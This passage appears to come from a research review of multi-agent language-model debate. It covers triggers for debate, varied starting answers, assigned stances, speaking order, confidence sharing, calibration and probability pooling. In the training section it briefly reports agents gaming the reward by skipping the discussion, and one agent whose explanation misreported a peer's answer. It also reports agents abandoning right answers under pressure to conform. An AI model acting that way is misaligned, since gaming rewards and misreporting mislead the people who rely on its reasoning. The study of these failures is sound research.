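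The large gain in mathematics deserves some caution. Gemini's 71.3% is lower than the 77% that Du and colleagues reported for the much weaker GPT-3.5 on the same kind of problem. Fan and colleagues capped replies at 512 tokens, which may have cut off some first answers, so debate may have helped partly by giving the model another chance to finish.

*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler signal to decide when to debate, the average probability the model assigned to the words of its first answer, or its stated confidence where those probabilities are unavailable. If the figure is above a threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise two more agents answer and all three revise once, making six replies in total. On 756 reasoning problems, GPT-4o-mini got 57.1% right with this method, using an average of 1.8 replies, compared with 57.3% when it debated every problem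 and 55.8% with a single reply.

Some of the reported gains can't have come from choosing when to debate. With Llama 3.3 70B, the system averaged 1.02 replies per problem. Since a debate adds five replies, it can have debated only about 3 of the 756 problems, yet it got about 11 more right than a single reply did, a gain of 1.5 points. A different prompt for the first answer may explain the rest. In another test, on 229 yes-or-no questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 70.7% right both when it debated everything and when it debated nothing. It got 71.2% right when it debated selectively, which is one more correct answer.

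The savings in both systems are better established than the gains in accuracy. Confidence alone also seems to be the weaker trigger for debate. Fan and colleagues tested the rule from Eo and colleagues on Gemini with a fixed threshold. It reached only 79.2% accuracy on the medical questions and 72.6% in mathematics because Gemini was often confident when it was wrong.

An overconfident agent can therefore prevent the debate that would have corrected it. If the company consulted only Agent A and skipped the debate whenever confidence exceeded 80%, there would be no debate, because A is 90% confident. If A had to write the case for waiting, it might mention the database. The company could also ask all three agents at round 0 and hold a debate only if they disagree, as they do here. This requires more replies at the start, and it won't catch a mistake that all three share.

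Ji trained a selector on first verdicts, confidence and disagreement. In a trial with 50 examples from each dataset, it reduced token use by 24% to 45% with no detectable loss of accuracy, although a trial that small could miss a loss of several percentage points.

### Starting from different answers

If all the agents begin with the same wrong answer, they have little to criticise. Zhu and colleagues therefore sample ten answers and start the debate from five of them, chosen to include as many distinct answers as possible. Suppose seven of the ten answers are "release", two are "wait" and one is "release to a tenth of the customers first". The selected five will always include the third option, which a random draw of five would miss half the time.

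The selection raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's increase is puzzling because its average number of distinct answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. About three in four of the added answers would have to be right to explain the increase, which is a high share for answers that five random samples had missed.

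Debates that started from the selected answers were more accurate than ordinary debates in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. The comparison with a plain majority vote is less favourable:

| | Qwen, vote | Qwen, varied start and debate | Llama, vote | Llama, varied start and debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 90.8% | 92.0% | **87.0%** | 86.3% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 80.8% | 83.6% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
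| Completing a description (HellaSwag) | 76.2% | 77.9% | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| MMLU, all subjects | **76.4%** | 74.3% | **71.1%** | 68.7% |
| MMLU, formal logic | 54.8% | 58.7% | 53.2% | 54.8% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 80.6% | 82.2% | **80.9%** | 80.5% |
| Graduate-level science | **33.5%** | 33.4% | 29.0% | 32.1% |
| School science | 88.0% | 88.4% | 83.2% | 87.7% |

Bold marks the five cases where the vote did better. Two of them are on the full MMLU, the broadest of the tests. The vote also used only five replies, whereas ten samples followed by four rounds of revision by five agents take 30. A vote over all ten samples would have been a fairer comparison.

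Zhu and colleagues prove that the selection improves a debate's chance of success, but the proof assumes that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts from more distinct answers, which is most of what a sceptic would question. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of starting answers and the gain from debating was 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama. Even correlations this small are statistically detectable with more than 26,000 debates, but variety explained less than 1% of the differences in gain.

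Selecting for variety also discards information about confidence. Before the selection, seven of ten samples favoured "release", which is some evidence for it. Afterwards, a rare answer can have as many advocates as a common one, and the agents have no information about the selection. A company that uses this method should keep the original ten answers, because their level of agreement is a useful signal of confidence that the five selected answers no longer show.

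Running different models is another way to get different answers. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of debate on 13 sets of questions, seven with text only and six with images. In standard debates on three of the text sets, mixed teams averaged 72.9%, the same as copies of the best model, while copies of the worst model averaged 63.6%. In the other kinds of debate and on the questions with images, mixed teams usually scored between the two, but nearer the best. Mixing models therefore rarely beat using only the best one, but it protected against choosing a bad one, which is useful to a company that doesn't know which model suits its question.

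Li and colleagues also tested debates in which each agent reasoned in a different way. In the text version, one agent reasoned step by step, one first considered a more general question, and one wrote a program. For all five models, these debates were less accurate than standard ones. The image version was more accurate than standard debate for all five, but this may be mainly because it included an approach that suited the questions, rather than because the approaches varied. One of its agents answered directly, and on medical images Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 45.4% of the time when it answered directly and 26.0% when it reasoned step by step.

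### Defending an assigned answer

Making an agent defend an alternative is a more forceful way to get it examined. *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tried this with GPT-3.5, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. For each candidate answer, one agent was told to explain why that answer was correct. A critic then tried to persuade each agent that it was wrong, and the agent replied. A judge read all the exchanges and chose an answer.

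This procedure answered 79.3% of 300 common-sense questions correctly, compared with 77.3% for a vote over seven independent answers and 77.0% for ordinary debate. Its leads on the other tests were similarly small, and with 300 questions each percentage is uncertain by more than two points.

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the critic. When the judge read only the one-sided justifications, accuracy on these questions fell to 75.0%, about the same as a single agent's 74.7%. Even GPT-3.5 could write a plausible case for a wrong answer, so a judge needed to see how well the case withstood criticism. On true-or-false claims, the agent defending the false side conceded in just over a third of cases, about ten percentage points more often than the agent defending the true side. When neither agent persuaded the other, the judge was right about twice as often as it was wrong.

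Accuracy fell when the debate included more wrong answers to defend, and when it ran for more rounds. The procedure also used about 2,470 tokens per question, compared with 720 for the vote. Fang and colleagues describe the procedure as a remedy for overconfidence, by which they mean that a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. They did not measure stated confidence.

Later results with assigned opposition are mostly poor. Li and colleagues tested Div-MAD, in which one agent must oppose whatever the other argues. Across the text questions, GPT-4o-mini averaged 60.1% with this method, 66.2% alone, and 68.7% in a standard debate where agents could agree. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 45.3%, 58.2% and 60.0%. Its accuracy on one mathematics test fell from 75.0% to 40.6%, while the 14-billion-parameter version stayed at about 80%. Bad arguments alone may not explain a drop that large,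 and the smaller model may also have often failed to follow the format or the question.

Eo and colleagues also found that a version of this method did worse than a single agent. Yet the debates that helped Gemini in the tests by Fan and colleagues were based on the same design. Gemini may cope better with forced disagreement, or implementation details may matter. Fang and colleagues' procedure gives each candidate answer its own defender and critic, whereas in Div-MAD the second agent's position depends on what the first one says. This difference could be important. Under their procedure, the Friday debate would have one agent defending "release" and another defending "wait", each facing its own critic, instead of a contrarian who attacks A.

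Giving agents different roles is a milder intervention than assigning them answers. In Ji's panel of a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, the advocate and the expert mostly made the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.86 between their errors. The correlation between the skeptic's errors and the advocate's was 0.52, and only 0.29 on one set of Wikipedia claims. But the panel accepted any verdict that two agents shared, so the advocate and the expert, who usually agreed, could outvote the skeptic.

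Rewording the agents' roles helped little. Ji had a program rewrite the three agents' instructions and tested seven versions on 120 new examples. The best version raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%. The panel had previously declined to give a verdict on all seven of the examples that this version fixed. On 49 of the 120 examples, the panel was wrong under every set of instructions.

### How many agents and how many rounds?

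Li and colleagues varied the number of agents in a standard debate. On mathematics problems, accuracy was 53.4% with two agents, 55.8% with three, 53.4% with four, 57.0% with five and 56.6% with six. On mathematics problems with images, it was 66.6% with two agents and 70.2% with six, but didn't rise steadily in between. Each figure comes from about 500 questions and is uncertain by around two points. More agents also cast more votes at the end, so even a real gain wouldn't show that the argument had improved.

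*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used logic puzzles in which each character always tells the truth, always lies, or may do either. Agents proposed a solution, then discussed and revised it one character at a time. On puzzles with four characters, the share of fully correct group solutions rose from 17.3% to 69.3%.

The group's low starting score makes the gain look larger than it was. Its initial solution was worse than the average agent's because voting on each character in the puzzle separately can combine parts of incompatible solutions or produce no majority. The average agent still improved greatly, from fully correct 35.3% of the time to 77.1%. But the procedure also made agents reconsider the puzzle one character at a time, and without a control in which agents did this alone, we can't tell how much of the gain came from reading the other agents' responses.

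Wu and colleagues then estimated which features of a debate were associated with more accurate final answers. The quality of the initial answers mattered most by far. A second pass through the puzzle had no clear effect. Larger teams did better, but the researchers had enlarged the team from three agents to four by adding the strongest one, so the result is weak evidence that size itself helps.

Debates that began without a clear majority also ended with more accurate answers than debates of similar initial quality that began with one. Pressure to agree with the majority is a plausible reason. Agents that started a round in a correct majority ended it correct more than 97% of the time. Among agents that started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up correct 34.4% of the time, and the weaker Flash-Lite only 3.6% of the time in one team. The difference could also come from the supervisor,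 a stronger model such as GPT-5, which decided the answer when the agents still had no majority at the end. Debates that began without a clear majority probably reached the supervisor more often.

Adding more rounds of debate seems to do little for accuracy. In the tests by Li and colleagues, accuracy fluctuated or levelled off as rounds were added, and on one set of mathematics problems it gradually fell after the first few. In an extra round, the agents repeat the same discussion without new information, while still under pressure to agree. For accuracy alone, there is little reason to plan more than one or two rounds, though the rules for when to stop also affect whether the final recommendation is coherent.

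Li and colleagues also read 100 failed debates to find out why they failed. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's false assumptions. In 17, the right answer came up, but the method for choosing the final answer didn't select it. The remaining 18 included debates that became repetitive and debates in which agents abandoned a right answer to join a wrong consensus. If that sample is typical, a better way of combining answers could fix about one failure in six, while most of the others would need different starting answers or new information.

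### Who speaks first and what agents can see

Ji ran every example in all six speaking orders, which separates the effect of order from the effect of the question. On five of the six datasets, accuracy differed by 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points between the best and worst orders. On the sixth, scientific claims, it ranged from 73.2% to 81.2%. The first speaker tended to pull the panel towards the verdict its role favoured, so panels rejected more claims when the skeptic spoke first and accepted more when the advocate did.

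No single order can be best for every question, because an order that makes the group more cautious helps only when the group would otherwise be too trusting. The company could run the Friday debate once with A first and once with C first. If the recommendation changed, the order would have decided it, and neither version would deserve much confidence. Running the debate twice doubles the computation, so it makes most sense for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

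Hiding the agents' names changed accuracy by one or two points at most on the three datasets where Ji tried it. Anonymity matters in human panels because people defer to status and fear embarrassment. Models may be influenced more by whether a message is labelled as their own, since Batra and colleagues found that this label alone made models give a message more weight.

Letting agents see the earlier discussion made a bigger difference. On the Wikipedia claims, Ji's panel was right 83.6% of the time when agents saw the full record of the previous round and 78.8% when they didn't. In other experiments, agents that could see their earlier reasoning were often harder to sway. Here, the same visibility went with better answers, although on only one dataset. It would also help C, whose objection would remain visible to everyone even if C stopped repeating it.

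### Convergence can be misleading

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) compared three rules for showing agents one another's messages with a condition in which agents worked alone. Three fairly small models forecast how 20 world events would affect US inflation, with five runs per event and two rounds per run. Under the first rule, agents could read what others had already written in the same round. Under the second, they saw only the previous round. The third added a judge model, which ranked the agents after the first round and silenced the lowest-ranked one. Higher-ranked agents then tended to speak earlier.

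The agents mentioned and responded to one another most when they could read the current round, in 32.0% of messages compared with 28.2% when they saw only the previous one. That difference could be due to chance. The rule with silencing produced by far the most convergence. Zargari Marandi measured this as

convergence = 1 − (variance of the final forecasts ÷ variance of the first forecasts)

with negative values set to zero. The average was 0.65 with silencing, 0.43 and 0.36 under the other two debate rules, and 0.33 when agents worked alone. The two debate rules without silencing were not reliably different from no contact at all.

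Silencing an agent can increase measured convergence even if none of the remaining agents changes its forecast. If a judge silences C in the Friday debate, and A and B repeat their 90% and 85%, the variance falls from 172 to 6 and convergence is 0.96. The experiment didn't measure whether the forecasts were accurate, so it gives no reason to think that the silenced agents were wrong. A company that wants to expose errors should be wary of any rule that removes the least popular or lowest-ranked agent before the others have responded to its argument.

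### Which choices have evidence on confidence?

Most of these experiments measured only accuracy and computation. Fan and colleagues used calibration error to train the classifier that starts debates, but did not report it for the final answers. Eo and colleagues used confidence to decide whether to debate and showed it to the agents, but scored only the answers. Zhu and colleagues raised accuracy in most tests by varying the starting answers. They also trained agents to state their confidence, but that was a separate intervention. M3MAD-Bench does not measure calibration. Ji measured confidence, but reported the effects of speaking order, anonymity and visible history only as changes in accuracy.

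In studies of human panels, the IDEA trial scored the experts' ranges for calibration, and the four-part question has a record of reducing overconfidence. For debates between language models, the best-supported choice is still the method Prasad and Nguyen tested, in which each agent must consider the opposing case before it states a probability. An agent that has prepared only one side, as in the preset-stance method, is a poor source for the final probability.

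A group can become more accurate without becoming less overconfident. Suppose a group is 85% confident and right 75% of the time. If a change to the procedure raises accuracy to 78% and confidence stays the same, overconfidence falls from 10 points to 7. But if the agents also find the new discussion more convincing and become 92% confident, overconfidence rises to 14 points. Researchers could tell which happens by collecting a probability from every agent at round 0 and again after the last round, and running a reflection control alongside.

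## Can agents share their confidence without spreading overconfidence?

Agents in a debate usually see one another's answers and reasons, and a procedure can also show them how confident each agent is. If more confident agents are more often right, this gives more influence to the agent that knows most. In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami and colleagues found that people made better joint decisions when they could tell each other directly how uncertain they were. Zhu and colleagues note that people also convey doubt through tone and facial expression, which a text debate lacks, so agents have to put their doubt into words or numbers.

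If confidence doesn't match accuracy, the most certain agent can win the debate even when it is wrong. In *CRAwDAD*, both models were more easily persuaded by more confident arguments, although it is unclear whether they responded to the confidence score or to better arguments that came with it. But in 577 cases, the first speaker began with a wrong answer and more than 90% confidence, and the debate corrected it.

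Agents that share their confidence can also raise each other's confidence without new evidence. Suppose A reads B's 85% and rises from 90% to 93%. If B then rises to 90% because of A's 93%, B has partly counted its own opinion as support. Confidence from later rounds may be a poor guide to correctness even without this effect. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents' confidence rose by 10.49 points, to near 90%, in debates that ended with a wrong answer, and by only 5.54 points in those that ended with a right one.

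Agents must also say what a shared figure refers to. C's 60% is the chance that a Friday release goes well. That is far below the 80% at which a release becomes worthwhile, so C's estimate clearly supports waiting. But another agent could read "wait, 60%" as only weak support for waiting.

### Asking for confidence, or measuring it

In *RECONCILE*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) had ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discuss questions for up to three rounds. Each agent gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. The program then showed every agent all the explanations, grouped by answer, with the confidence figures. It also showed human explanations that had previously led one of the other agents to correct a mistake. A weighted vote decided the final answer.

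Because models tend to state high confidence whatever the question, Chen and colleagues spread the figures out with a fixed table.

| Stated confidence | Weight in the vote |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just below 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just below 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 and below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

With this table, one agent can decide the outcome alone. An agent that claims complete certainty has a weight of 1.0 and outvotes two agents that state 0.85 and 0.75, whose weights add up to 0.8. If the stated confidences were used as weights, the two would win by 1.60 to 1.00. Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and confidence is unrelated to who is right. A majority vote of the three is then right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for the certain agent alone.

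On 100 yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, taking the most confident agent's answer gave 74.7% accuracy, a simple majority vote 77.1%, and a vote weighted by confidence 79.0%. When Chen and colleagues removed confidence from both the discussion and the vote, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 77.7%, a difference of about one question, and repeated runs varied by as much. Replacing the three models with copies of ChatGPT lowered accuracy much further, to 72.2%. The researchers also chose the weights by comparing several tables on two of their test tasks, which biases the results on those tasks in favour of the table they kept.

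*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) measures the models' confidence instead of asking them to state it. Its simplest measure is entropy, averaged over the reply. Entropy describes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. It is zero when one word has all the probability, and about 0.69 when two words have half each.

They tried two ways of sharing each agent's confidence. The first was to write a score from 1 to 10 into the other agents' prompts. The program scaled the scores to average about 5, so they show which agents are surer than others but not how sure any agent is. Three equally confident agents would all get a 5, whether they all knew the answer or were all guessing.

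The second method changed the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. The program increased the weight on words from agents with low uncertainty and reduced it for the rest, keeping the total for all agents' replies the same. For example, if two replies each received 20% of the attention and their uncertainties were 0.5 and 1.0, their new shares would be 26.7% and 13.3%. This method requires a model whose code researchers can modify.

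With Mistral-7B, a small open model, ordinary debate averaged 53% accuracy across five tests. Putting entropy scores in the prompt raised the average to 54%, and using them to adjust the agents' attention raised it to at most 55%. Entropy was a weak measure, with an AUROC of about 0.63. To test a perfect measure, Yoffe and colleagues used the answer key to give right agents the top confidence score and wrong agents the lowest. Accuracy then rose to 67% through attention, but only to 57% through the prompt. Poor measurement was therefore only part of the problem, since the agents made little use of the scores in the prompt even when they were always correct.

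### Correcting the scores first

A program can also correct overconfident scores before the other agents see them. Lin and Hooi (2025) did this in ConfMAD, a system described in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*. They first had the agents answer a separate set of questions with known answers, then used the results to fit a correction.

The simplest correction sorts past answers into bins. If an agent was right on 70 of the 100 earlier answers to which it gave 90% or more, its next 95% becomes 70%. Another correction, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve:

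corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(As + B))

Here s is the original score, and the program chooses A and B to match the earlier results.

GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. The agents worked alone for one round, then spoke in turn for two. They were prompted to pay special attention to the confidence scores. The table shows accuracy averaged over both pairs and four tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

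| Confidence shown to the agents | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.7% |
| Word probability, uncorrected | 74.4% |
| Word probability, Platt scaling | 76.0% |
| Stated confidence, uncorrected | 75.1% |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 76.3% |
| Stated confidence, bins | 74.1% |

Platt scaling helped on average, but Lin and Hooi found that removing the correction did not consistently lower accuracy. On competition mathematics with Llama, uncorrected scores did slightly better than Platt-scaled ones for both kinds of confidence. With stated confidence, the bins did worse on average than no correction.

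Part of the gain over debate without confidence comes from the rule for choosing the final answer. If two agents still disagreed, the program took the more confident agent's answer when confidence scores were available, and otherwise chose at random. The agents also revised their answers better. With Platt scaling, each agent's own final accuracy was higher on every test than in debate without confidence.

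Correcting stated confidence probably helps most when the agents are different models. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence, and another is right 80% of the time when it states 85%. Correcting both figures reverses their order, so the answer more likely to be right gets the higher score. Copies of one model would all get the same correction, so Platt scaling would lower their scores without changing which copy ranks highest.

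This kind of correction is the closest thing in these experiments to a verified track record. Batra and colleagues found that models give more weight to a peer described as having a good record, but those records were invented. ConfMAD's program computes the score from checked answers, so an agent can't simply claim a good record. No one seems to have directly tested whether agents respond better to a verified record than to a peer's stated confidence.

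Correcting an agent's stated confidence is difficult without enough checked answers to similar questions. Lin and Hooi leave open whether a correction fitted to one set of questions works on another, and the software company has only about a dozen comparable updates. If an agent judged 9 of 12 correctly, its estimated success rate would be 75% with a standard error of 12.5 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish an agent that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time.

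### Training agents to state and use confidence

Zhu and colleagues trained the agents with a method they call confidence-modulated debate. Each agent gives its answer with a whole-number confidence score from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). In the next round, every agent reads the others' reasoning, answers and scores before it revises its own response.

The first stage of training teaches a model to state calibrated scores. It begins with a few steps of ordinary fine-tuning, using target scores based on how often the model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. Reinforcement learning follows, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that earn a high reward. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward for confidence is

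z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w)

where w is the score converted to a number between 0 and 1, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer is right 60% of the time. Using natural logarithms, stating 0.6 earns on average

0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67

while stating 0.9 earns

0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 = −0.98

The average reward is highest when w equals the true chance of being right, so this rule rewards honesty, as the Brier score does, but it penalizes confident mistakes more severely. Stating 0.99 in the same case earns −1.85, and the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as w approaches 1.

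Training on ordinary questions didn't work well. The model was usually right and stated a confidence of 10, so most of its replies earned the same reward and gave it little to learn from. Zhu and colleagues therefore switched to harder questions, which the model got right about half the time.

The second stage uses debate prompts and adds a reward for a correct answer, so that a model learns to use its peers' confidence scores when they help. At first the agents took a shortcut, giving only a final answer and ignoring the others' reasoning and confidence. Adding a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical" brought the discussion back, but an agent can write such phrases without using the scores.

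One published example shows that an agent's confidence can rise with little support from the replies it reads. Agents were asked which phase the Moon is in when it sets at noon. One agent answered "full" with a confidence score of 3, then read four replies with scores of 2 or 3. It switched to the correct answer, "third quarter", and raised its confidence to 8, although only one peer had given that answer, with a score of 2. The agent's explanation also misreported which answer that peer had given.

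The table shows average accuracy across the eight reported columns, two of which are individual MMLU subjects. Every debate used five copies of the same model.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over first answers | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary debate | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Debate trained with confidence | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Varied start, trained without the confidence reward | 73.1% | 69.3% |
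| Varied start, trained with the confidence reward | 75.1% | 70.6% |

The last two rows are the best test of confidence because both start from a varied selection of answers and involve training. Adding confidence raised the average by 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama, with gains in 15 of the 16 individual comparisons. The lead over the majority vote is harder to interpret because the vote used the untrained models. Some of that lead could come from training on similar questions, though debate with confidence also beat the vote on two sets of science questions not used in training.

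Training also improved the scores. On hard questions, AUROC rose from 0.576 to 0.754 for Qwen and from 0.644 to 0.763 for Llama. Calibration error fell from 0.217 to 0.153 for Qwen and from 0.257 to 0.167 for Llama, which is still sizeable. Zhu and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.046 for the trained Qwen. Under the usual definition, that is too low to be consistent with the model's reported accuracy and AUROC, so AUROC is probably the safer guide to the improvement.

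### When weighting by confidence helps

In the unweighted counting model of debate, expected belief in the right answer never changes. Zhu and colleagues altered the model so that an agent adds each answer's confidence to the count instead of adding 1. They proved that expected belief in the right answer then rises if right answers receive a larger share of the total confidence than their share of the answers, as they do when more confident answers are more often right.

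The earlier example had three agents who each began with counts of 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, so that their belief was 66.7%. Here is what one round of weighted debate does to it:

| Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Expected belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 66.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 69.9% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 63.3% |

If the more confident answers are more often wrong, weighting by confidence does harm, and each further round can add to it.

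The proof has a small gap because it treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. Suppose an agent with the same counts reads a single answer, which is right two-thirds of the time. Right answers come with a confidence of either 0.1 or 1.0, equally often, and wrong ones always with 0.5. Right answers have the higher average confidence, but expected belief falls from 66.67% to 66.63%. The conclusion holds under the stricter condition that right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed any given level of confidence.

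In real models, most measured correlations between confidence and correctness are positive but weak. Ji found a correlation of +0.10 after debate, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found correlations between 0.024 and 0.166 before debate. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, GPT-4o's average stated confidence at round 0 was 99.45% for right answers and 97.20% for wrong ones, and the published spreads imply a correlation of about 0.25. This meets the condition but has little effect, because right answers made up 75.1% of all answers and received 75.6% of the total confidence. With the two average confidences as weights, belief in the example above would rise from 66.7% to 66.9%.

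Even these correlations may be too favourable, because they pool many questions. A model may be more confident on easy questions, where it is usually right, without being any better at telling who is right in a particular disagreement. Within a debate, only the second ability helps. Lin and Hooi measured it by taking the cases in which GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 disagreed and had different scores, and counting how often the agent with the right answer was the more confident one. These figures are for word probabilities:

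| | Before debate | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), uncorrected | 60.8% | 27.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), Platt scaling | 66.8% | 57.5% |
| Hard reasoning tasks, Platt scaling | 61.4% | 51.4% |
| Hard reasoning tasks, bins | 55.2% | 48.8% |

Before the debate, the right agent was more confident in every case, though not by much. After one round, the wrong agent had the higher uncorrected score in 72 of 99 disagreements, so giving these scores more weight would push the group towards errors. Selection may explain part of this change, since the first round may have settled the disagreements in which the right agent was clearly more confident. But the next round still has to resolve the disagreements that remain.

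Other evidence on later rounds is mixed. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested Qwen on hard exam questions, in a debate where agents could see one another's confidence. After debate, Qwen's confidence was only 1.4 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 4.2 points after reconsidering alone. Ji's agents, by contrast, became slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones after debating. If a company shows agents one another's confidence, the round 0 figures seem safer, because no agent has yet influenced another's confidence.

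### Keeping confidence private

Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between hidden and visible confidence, using logic puzzles. Showing agents each other's stated confidence scores was associated with a gain of 2.3 percentage points in accuracy, with a standard error of 1.7, so the effect could easily be zero. The effect on agreement was also too small to distinguish from chance. In Prasad and Nguyen's contests, debaters' confidence rose by about 11 points whether or not they could see each other's bets.

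Wu and colleagues expected that visible confidence scores might let overconfidence spread. They found that a team whose weakest agent was more confident than its stronger members did worse than several other teams, even though it debated with its scores hidden. Seeing the scores therefore can't have caused that team's poor result. Its weaker members or their arguments are more likely explanations.

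Confidence scores can be useful even if the agents never see each other's. Elahi and colleagues collect a confidence score from each of two agents before and after a single exchange, and a separate program combines the scores with the answers. This approach would let the company use C's doubts in the final estimate without telling A and B how strong those doubts are.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) uses confidence to decide when one agent should consult others. A leader first answers alone, and the program checks the lowest word probability and the highest word entropy in its answer. If neither crosses a threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise, another agent criticises the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still uncertain, a supporting agent responds, and after that the program may call in an expert agent. Only the leader revises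 its answer, and it consults one agent at a time, so a confident agent can't sway a whole group at once.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this method got 87.2% of 500 mathematics problems right, compared with 80.0% for a single answer, 86.4% for a vote over seven answers and 74.8% for ordinary debate. It used about 1,100 tokens per problem, against 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for the debate. Its gain in accuracy over voting was usually small, and much less clear than its saving in tokens. On the same problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 74.2% with this method and 73.8% with voting. Those scores may be unreliable, because the model's single answers were right 73.0% of the time on this mixed set but 79.8% of the time on a set of only the hardest problems.

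The method relies on the leader's confidence to indicate when it needs help. In a check on 2,000 mathematics answers from the two models, accuracy was 85.5% when every word of the answer had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% when at least one word fell below 0.50. Low confidence was a useful warning, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and the method would normally leave such answers uncriticized. The paper's proof that consulting others improves accuracy assumes that consultation helps the leader when a consulted agent is right and, on average, does no harm when none is. The second assumption is doubtful, since Hao and colleagues found that plausible false arguments often lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

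## How should several answers become one recommendation with one probability?

The rule used to combine the agents' answers can change the recommendation. Suppose the company asks two further agents, D and E, whether a Friday release would run until Monday without a rollback. Both answer yes, D with 80% confidence and E with 70%. Averaging gives 75%, which means waiting, because at the company's costs releasing is cheaper only above 80%. Another standard rule, which adds the two estimates on the log-odds scale, gives 90%, which means releasing.

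To add log-odds, a program converts each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), sums the results and converts the total back to a probability. D's 1.39 and E's 0.85 add up to 2.23, which corresponds to 90%. Adding log-odds is equivalent to multiplying odds, which is easier to follow. D's odds of 4 to 1 multiplied by E's odds of 7 to 3 give 28 to 3. The combined probability is higher than either agent's own estimate, whereas an average can't exceed the higher of the two.

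### When each rule is right

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the conditions under which each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is right when the estimates assume different situations and only one of those situations will apply. If D's 80% assumes two engineers on call, E's 70% assumes one, and the two rotas are equally likely, the chance of a smooth weekend is 75%. If one rota is more likely, the estimate that assumes it gets more weight.

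Adding log-odds is right when the agents have independent evidence about the same situation, for example if D has read only the test results and E only the server logs. Both estimates must also be calibrated, and both agents must have started from even odds.

The last condition is easy to overlook. An estimate of 80% is encouraging if half of all releases go smoothly, but discouraging if nine in ten do. When both agents start from a shared base rate π, each estimate already contains it, so a program has to divide it out once:

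combined odds = (D's odds × E's odds) × (1 − π)/π

With a base rate of 90%, the odds of 28 to 3 fall to about even, or 51%. The same two answers can therefore justify 90% or 51%, depending on the base rate the agents started from. The company's last dozen updates caused no trouble, so its base rate is probably well above half, and simply adding log-odds would count that good record twice.

Tammet and colleagues also simulated using the wrong rule, scoring each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. When the evidence was independent, averaging lost 21% of the possible improvement over forecasting 50% every time. When the estimates described alternative situations, adding log-odds did worse than forecasting 50% every time. Averaging therefore seems safer when nobody knows how the agents' evidence is related.

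Tests that count only right and wrong answers can miss these differences. For two agents, both rules always put the result on the same side of 50%, so they give the same yes-or-no answer. Their answers can differ at other thresholds, such as the company's 80%.

### When agents repeat the same evidence

If D and E have read the same test report and each concludes 80%, adding their log-odds gives 94%, although the one report justifies only 80%. With ten such agents, the same addition would give 99.9999%. Debating agents are somewhere between fully shared evidence and full independence.

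One remedy is to multiply the sum of the agents' log-odds by a factor w. With two agents, w = 1 treats their evidence as independent, and w = 1/2 averages their log-odds, which treats their evidence as identical.

No single w is exactly right when the agents' evidence only partly overlaps. Suppose both agents start from even odds and read a test report that favours a smooth weekend by 4 to 1. D also reads one server log and E reads another, each favouring trouble by 3 to 1. Each agent ends at 4 to 3, or 57%, and answers yes. But the report and both logs together give 4 to 9, or 31%. No positive w can turn two estimates above 50% into one below it, so the agents would have to tell each other about the logs to reach 31%. In a simulation with this kind of overlap, Tammet and colleagues found that the best common factor was 0.6, but even that lost accuracy.

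### Why forecasters push averages outward

Researchers who study human forecasters usually average the forecasts and then move the result closer to 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two justifications in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. First, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a forecaster who ought to say 98% can err upwards by only two points but downwards by many. Random errors therefore pull the average towards 50%. Second, each forecaster has only part of the available information. If two people reach 80% from different evidence, someone who had all of it would be surer than either.

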